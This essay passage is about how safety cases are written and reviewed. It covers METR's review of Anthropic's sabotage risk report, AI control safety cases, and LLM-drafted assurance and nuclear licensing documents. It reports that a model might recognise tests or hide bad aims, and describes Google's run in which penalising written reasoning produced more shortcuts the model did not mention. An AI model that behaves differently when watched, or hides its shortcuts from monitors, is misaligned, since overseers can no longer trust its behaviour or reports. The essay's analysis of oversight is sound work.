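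For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR the full text of the risk report, including five passages removed from the public version, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It rated 15 of the report's claims and found significant problems with the reasoning behind eight. It did not disagree with any of the claims, but was uncertain whether the model was incapable of hiding bad aims from Anthropic's tests.

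Two of METR's criticisms concern whether Anthropic's analysis could have reached a different conclusion. METR said that Anthropic made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks and never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would indicate dangerous aims. Its main evidence that Opus 4.6 had limited abilities was a small survey of its own employees. METR also worried that the model could recognize when it was being tested, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence.

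METR (2026) was harsher about the February risk report's section on automated research, judging in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating an important field since its release.

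That is a sound reason to believe in May that Opus 4.6 was safe, but it can't justify releasing the model on 5 February. The same problem affects the sabotage review, where METR (2026) admitted that it would have been less confident without several weeks of uneventful public use. So far as anyone can tell, Anthropic was right, but its evidence was partly inadequate when it made the decision. As with the Nimrod, uneventful use is also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

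### Internal challenge at OpenAI

Outside reviewers see only what a developer shows them, so it matters a great deal whether employees feel able to object. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation found they had broken its rules on sensitive information, and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and that he replied that talking to METR was the job.

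The published accounts do not settle who is right. Either way, other employees who are unsure what is allowed may tell an outside evaluator less. The three researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement. If so, approval by OpenAI's internal reviewers is weaker evidence of safety than it was, but nobody has measured this.

Anthropic's written policy offers some protection. At least 200 employees receive the complete risk report, staff can report breaches anonymously, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns. How well these measures work in practice depends on how the company treats the first person who uses them to delay a major release.

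### Proposals for AI safety cases

Several researchers want developers to write full safety cases like those in older industries. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four kinds: that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy although capable of harm, and that credible AI advisers vouch for it.

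How early a developer can write a safety argument depends on the kind of argument. Nobody can show that a model is incapable of serious harm before training it, because its abilities are hard to predict, but a developer can design and test much of a control argument beforehand, because it relies on restrictions and monitoring. Before joining OpenAI, Korbak led *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (2025), whose co-authors included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute has sponsored such sketches and templates because developers do not yet know how to write a complete safety case for much more capable models.

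Supporters of safety cases recognize the problem of bias. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers read each safety case alongside a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. This goes further than Haddon-Cave's "Risk Cases", because someone else writes the opposing argument. Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), favour using safety cases in both self-regulation and law, but accept that more work is needed before safety cases can substantially inform decisions.

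In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, thought that if very powerful AI arrived within a few years, companies would be unlikely to produce safety cases that gave high assurance, and unlikely to stop when they couldn't. A company in that position might still write a document called a safety case, but it would be under great pressure to make its argument support the existing schedule.

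### Which remedies would transfer

Fixing the exact tests before training, as the water company fixed its criteria, would probably work badly. Anthropic tried something like it in its first policy and dropped it in 2024, because its best tests kept changing and the old ones could miss new dangers. The wording of a threshold is easier to keep fixed, so a developer could freeze it when training starts and judge the finished model by it. If the developer improved the wording in the meantime, it could publish the result under both versions. Anthropic already publishes every change to its policy, so the extra work would be small. California requires developers to justify important changes within 30 days, but that justification can come after the decision it affects.

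Staged reports suit AI better than construction, because a developer can pause and resume a training run without rebuilding anything. Before a large run, the developer could write a short report setting out the planned safeguards and the conditions for stopping. It could write another before internal use, with the first test results, and a full report before release. The early reports would contain more intentions than evidence, as they do for nuclear plants. Anthropic's 24-hour review and OpenAI's pause suggest that both companies could run such a scheme, although a one-day review leaves little time to find problems or act on them.

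Regular reports on the whole company would cover what happens between releases. After trying such reports with several developers, METR (2026) found them much more promising for risks from misaligned models than assessing one model on the day of its public release. But a fast-moving developer may release several models between reports, so it would still need a shorter assessment before each important decision.

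Independent audit could help most, but its value depends largely on what the auditor examines and when. Anthropic's policy provides for an annual outside check that it has followed its own procedures, but a company could pass such a check with complete paperwork and a weak argument. A full outside review of a risk report is required only if the report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and the public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but did not for the August 2026 report, according to thezvi.

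Even when a review takes place, Anthropic only has to send the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board, and it asks them to comment within 30 days. The company says it would like reviewers to finish before the board considers the report and may require this later. It could also ask reviewers to rely only on evidence available when it made its decision, so that weeks of uneventful use could not make up for a weak argument.

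## What changes when language models draft the safety argument

Large language models can now draft much of a safety case. A company that wanted to defend a finished design used to need consultants for weeks or months, but a model can produce a defence in an afternoon. Engineers can also use a model before the design freeze to look for hazards in several designs while they can still choose any of them.

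### What a long document used to tell a reviewer

When a safety case took months to write, reviewers could infer from its arrival that somebody qualified had spent time thinking about the plant. Writing it also gave that person chances to notice problems, since an engineer who can't justify a design in writing may go back to the drawings. The effort was never strong evidence that the design was safe, as the four years spent on the Nimrod safety case show. But inventing an argument for a bad design cost money, and some companies may have found it cheaper to fix the design.

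A language model removes most of the work of writing a safety argument, whether the argument is weak or strong. If a company can get 200 well-organized pages in a day for either a good design or a bad one, a reviewer can no longer tell the two apart by the document's length, organization, fluent prose, or neat diagram of claims and evidence.

Cheap drafting also lets a company choose among arguments. Suppose an analyst could defend many sets of assumptions about a safety measure, and one set in ten would justify rejecting it. A consultant with time for one analysis would probably find that the company should install the measure. If the company has a model try 20 independent sets, the chance of at least one rejection is

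1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 percent,

and the company can submit that analysis alone. An expert could defend every figure in it.

Checking is harder to speed up than drafting, because the reviewer has to compare the text with the plant and think of what the text leaves out. Suppose inspectors can properly check 400 claims a month. If companies submit 500, a false claim has an 80 percent chance of being checked. If faster drafting raises the number to 2,000, the chance falls to 20 percent, and inspectors would have to work four times as fast to restore it. Models may help, but a model that has only the document can't check whether a valve is in its documented location.

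Scientific publishing is already under this kind of pressure. On 1 October 2026 arXiv, which hosts papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month and called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years. A safety regulator receives far fewer documents, but each takes much longer to check.

### Experiments on generated safety cases

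Researchers have mostly tested whether a model can write something that resembles a good safety case. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation*, Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-Coder-30B write 70 assurance cases for a wildfire monitor. An assurance case has the same structure as a safety case but can cover other properties, here cybersecurity. The model received one legal requirement at a time and could search the manufacturer's documents.

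The model cited a document for 307 of its 356 pieces of evidence, or 86 percent. The other 49 had no citation, which may be a useful warning that the manufacturer has no evidence to offer. The count doesn't measure whether the cited evidence is correct. A separate program judged whether claims followed from their support. It was right 88 percent of the time on no more than 30 pairs of statements from an independent audit. The person in charge of the product rated the program's explanations 3.06 out of 5 for plausibility.

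*Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compares 217 cases generated by GPT-4o with a few written by people. The generated cases contained matches for 75 to 99 percent of the elements in the human-written cases, such as claims and evidence. The links between elements, which represent the reasoning, matched much less closely, scoring 0.18 in one dataset and 0.50 in the other, where 1 is perfect agreement.

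Even the first result may overstate the model's performance, because the matching method, as defined, sets no minimum similarity, and the average similarity of the texts was only about 0.04 to 0.1 out of 1. The model may simply have written enough elements to pair off. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may connect their arguments better. A classifier could usually tell generated cases from human ones, which might help a regulator decide where to look but wouldn't show whether an argument was sound.

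People often do the hardest part of a safety argument before the model starts. In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang wrote a safety case by hand for the part of a self-driving system that predicts how other road users will move. They then had a model re-create it using the 16 documents they had produced along the way. Those documents drew on their own hazard analysis, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model would have found the hazards. They think combining human experts with models is promising.

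NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman (2025) were more sceptical. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, they found 14 works on the subject, eight of which tested how well the models performed. Some tested a model on the rules of safety case notation, which are in online manuals. Six checked whether a model could reproduce a human example, but the examples were small, came from academic papers and might have been in the model's training data. Graydon and Lehman concluded that nobody had shown that the models' abilities extend to full safety arguments.

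Much of this work builds on a few studies of older models. In 2023 Sivakumar and colleagues had moderate success in getting GPT-4 to write safety cases. Later tools include *SmartGSN* (2024), which partly automates the management of assurance cases. The newer systems search a company's own documents instead of relying on what the model learned in training. But *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) still describes systematic evaluation of the quality of generated fragments as a gap.

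In the most relevant test for late ALARP arguments, researchers would ask a model to justify a design they know to be unsafe. This was not done in any of the experiments above, nor was a model asked to argue both sides. Researchers could take ten sound designs, put a serious flaw into a copy of each, and ask a model for the best safety case for all 20. Engineers who had not seen the originals would then try to pick out the flawed designs. If they did no better than chance, a generated safety case would be worthless as evidence, however well it scored for structure and citations. Recording how often the model refused, or pointed out the flaw without being asked, would also be useful.

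### Drafting nuclear licence applications

The nuclear industry has gone furthest in using models for real safety documents. A US executive order of May 2025 gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. The head of Atomic Canyon, which is training a model on more than 50 million pages of NRC documents, told Axios that AI would be key to meeting such deadlines (*AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing*, 2025). Microsoft, Westinghouse and Lloyd's Register have similar projects.

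The most detailed results come from Idaho National Laboratory, where Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara, in *From Data to Evidence*, had a model use about 140 documents to draft a safety analysis report for a research reactor at Idaho State University. The model wrote 47 of the report's 53 sections. The researchers told it to cite a source for every factual claim and to insert a marker wherever the sources lacked something the NRC requires.

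| First draft | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to generate | About 90 minutes |
| Sections with at least one marked gap | 28 of 47 |
| Marked gaps | 201 |
| Critical factual errors | 4 |
| Unsupported claims about systems the reactor lacks | 6 |
| Sections redrafted afterwards | 9 |

In one error, the model described the reactor's low-enriched uranium fuel as highly enriched. The search had retrieved general NRC guidance written for other types of reactor. A sentence can have a genuine source and still be false of the plant, so a reviewer has to check that the source applies as well as that it exists. Mandelli and colleagues corrected the errors by changing the instructions for each section, and report no unsupported claims after the redraft.

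They regard the 201 markers as a success, because a human author might have written around the missing information in fluent prose. That is fair, but the model inserted the markers because its instructions asked for them, and a company in a hurry could instruct the same model to leave no gaps.

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that a tool from the company Everstar had converted an existing safety analysis into part of an NRC licence application. The tool produced 208 pages in a day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks. According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), an expert said the result was what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document", or first version. The tool had some trouble distinguishing a safety limit from a normal operating range. Even if this error affects little of the text, it matters because an operator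 who confused the two could run a reactor too close to danger.

The saving is large for that task but may be small for the whole process. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) contrasts the roughly $500 million and seven years associated with NuScale, a developer of small reactors, with targets of $10 million and 18 months. An analysis of more than 1,200 documents found that exchanges of information, such as NRC questions and audits, dominate dealings between applicants and the regulator. A faster first draft helps with these only if it leads to fewer questions. It might, because the Idaho system also found three places where chapters gave different values for the same quantity, and the NRC asks about such discrepancies.

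AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that licensing documents exist so that the people responsible for a reactor understand and control its risks, and that generating the documents with a language model misses this purpose. A model could write convincing text with subtle errors, and people tend to trust what a machine produces. Checking the text properly might then take longer than writing it. The institute has since called for a ban in *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process*.

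Some of its evidence is out of date because models have improved greatly since it was collected. It cites a 2024 test of factual questions in which models answered fewer than half correctly, and a study from early 2025 in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19 percent slower. But the argument about understanding doesn't depend on how often models make mistakes, because an engineer could submit a flawless document without having learned anything from it.

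Safety case researcher Robin Bloomfield makes a similar point, with more sympathy for the technology, in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025). Bloomfield separates the struggle that builds understanding from the struggle with large, complicated documents. A company that regards the safety case as just a document will automate both. One that cares about understanding would automate the formatting and cross-references and leave its engineers to work out why the plant is safe.

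Supporters can answer that this is what they intend. The Department of Energy wants experts to design and validate while AI speeds up the work in between. No published test has measured whether the experts will spend the weeks they save on hazards or the company will shorten the schedule by that much.

The NRC is adopting AI for its own work. Its plans for 2026 include AI support for acceptance reviews, licensing and inspections, and in January it listed tests of general models from OpenAI and Google for drafting and summarizing non-sensitive information. Its chief data officer, Basia Sall, said in June that AI was shortening reviews (Graham 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The NRC's expectations for applicants who draft with AI are less clear. In April the Department of Energy was still seeking a formal NRC working group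 on the subject.

In both the Idaho and Everstar tests, the model worked from safety documents that people had already written. Neither test could show whether a model helps engineers choose a better design.

### Using models before the choice

Because a language model can argue for any position, it is useful for arguing against the favoured design. Safety researchers call a reason to doubt an argument a defeater. *CoDefeater* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to search for defeaters in two real case studies, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) tried a stronger model. In one study that Graydon and Lehman reviewed, a model examined 58 propositions from an argument about the Large Hadron Collider and fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had found.

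Bloomfield gave the same engineering report to ChatGPT and Gemini and compared their objections. Both found similar core risks, such as faulty tools and incomplete requirements, but each also raised points that the other missed. Biologists estimate fish populations by tagging one catch and counting the tagged fish in the next, and Bloomfield applied the same method to the objections. Two lists of 40 with 23 objections in common, for example, would suggest a total of

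40 × 40 ÷ 23 = about 70.

Bloomfield's estimate was also about 70, though he presented it as speculation. The method assumes the two lists are independent. Models trained on much the same text tend to produce the same objections, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

Neither model found the objection that Bloomfield considered most important, although both found the general class it belongs to. He also warned that a long list can obscure the important points, and that generating objections is "somewhat addictive" and can displace thinking. Graydon and Lehman suggest that if models have absorbed common patterns of objection, engineers could instead use a checklist of those patterns, which would be cheaper. A fair trial would compare the model with the checklist, not with an engineer who has neither.

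Models could also make it practical to compare more options. The MOD's approach of developing a separate safety case for each serious design would take less work. In April, the water company's engineers could ask a model for a rough safety argument and a list of objections for each disinfection system.

Keeping records current is a more modest use of language models, and some results support it. The Idaho system tracks which version of each document is in force and gives priority to the latest. One of the three conflicts it found arose because a source gave a power limit from before an amendment. Human reviewers often miss such differences between chapters written months apart, and an outdated safety case can mislead the people who run the plant.

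These results are promising, but they concern only lists and documents. None of the studies followed a project to see whether its engineers analysed their options earlier or changed a design.

### A model's account of its reasons

Suppose a company chose piped ammonia for its warehouse in April, and in September an engineer asks a model why. If the files contain no reasons, the model can still supply good ones, such as ammonia's efficiency and familiarity. That answer is a post hoc justification even if nobody meant to deceive, and it may read better than the real minutes. The engineer should therefore instruct the model to quote reasons only from dated documents and to report when there are none.

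A model's explanation of its own recommendation needs similar caution, because it is more text from the same system, and training can change what the text mentions without changing what the model does. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated how much it had improved.

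This was one accidental run, which Google gave as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. A company that uses a model to draft documents doesn't normally retrain it. The risk would be greater if a supplier trained a drafting tool on which explanations reviewers accept, because the tool might learn to leave out whatever provokes questions.

Asking a model to check its own work can also hide a mistake. Bloomfield had Gemini turn 285 real safety claims into short logical statements and then back into English. The process changed or lost the meaning of 36 claims, about 13 percent. One claim lost the words "necessary to support safe operations". Comparing the final English with the original exposed many of these losses. But if the model misreads a claim at the start and then translates that misreading faithfully, the logical statement and the final English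 will agree, and the error may go unnoticed.

An engineer can learn more by changing the facts given to the model. If the model's stated reason for recommending bleach is that it is cheap, the engineer can double the price and ask again in a fresh session. A recommendation that never changes probably did not depend on the price. The engineer should repeat each version several times, since a model's answers can vary by chance.

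### What a regulator could ask for

A regulator could require companies to keep every prompt and draft. A prompt from March asking for a comparison of three options is good evidence of an early analysis. If the engineer instead asked in September for a justification of the selected option, that is strong evidence that the argument was written after the choice. The regulator could also use the log to find out whether a company ran 20 analyses and submitted only one. The Idaho system already attaches a timestamp and a digital fingerprint to each piece of source material, so the record-keeping need not be expensive. However, an engineer could avoid the log by using a private account and pasting in the result.

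Writing an opposing case used to double the work, but a model can produce a first draft with little effort. Opposing cases, which Clymer and colleagues proposed for AI systems under the name "risk case", could therefore become routine in other industries. The company should not write the opposing case alone, because it could ask the model for a weak one. The regulator could choose the model and the instructions, then have an engineer pick the five most serious objections for the company to answer. This limits the number of objections the company has to deal with, but it relies on the engineer's judgement of which five matter.

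Automatic reviewers need the same independence. Researchers have begun to test models as reviewers, as in *LLMs as Judges* (2025), and the Department of Energy plans a reviewing agent to check generated documents against NRC guidance before submission. Such checks should catch omissions. But if a company can run the regulator's checker before submitting, it can revise the text until it passes, and a pass will then be weak evidence that the plant is safe.

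An oral examination tests understanding more directly. The inspector picks claims at random and asks the responsible engineer to explain each one without the document. If the engineer can't explain a fifth of the claims in a long safety case, the chance that ten questions will expose at least one of them is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89 percent.

Questioning the engineers takes an afternoon and fits the nuclear industry's existing rule that only suitably qualified and experienced people may do safety work. Nervous engineers will do worse than they deserve, and confident ones better. Some will rehearse with a language model beforehand, but those who rehearse until they understand the answers will have learned something about the plant.

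Reviewers can also rely more on evidence that writing alone can't supply. If a safety case assumes that a worker will reach a manual valve within five minutes, someone can time the walk. Inspectors can get quotations and purchase orders directly from suppliers, since a model can also produce convincing forgeries. Such evidence is scarce early in a project, when the valve may not exist yet. Accepting only this evidence would push the safety argument back towards the end of the design, so at concept stage regulators would have to rely mainly on the opposing case and the oral examination.
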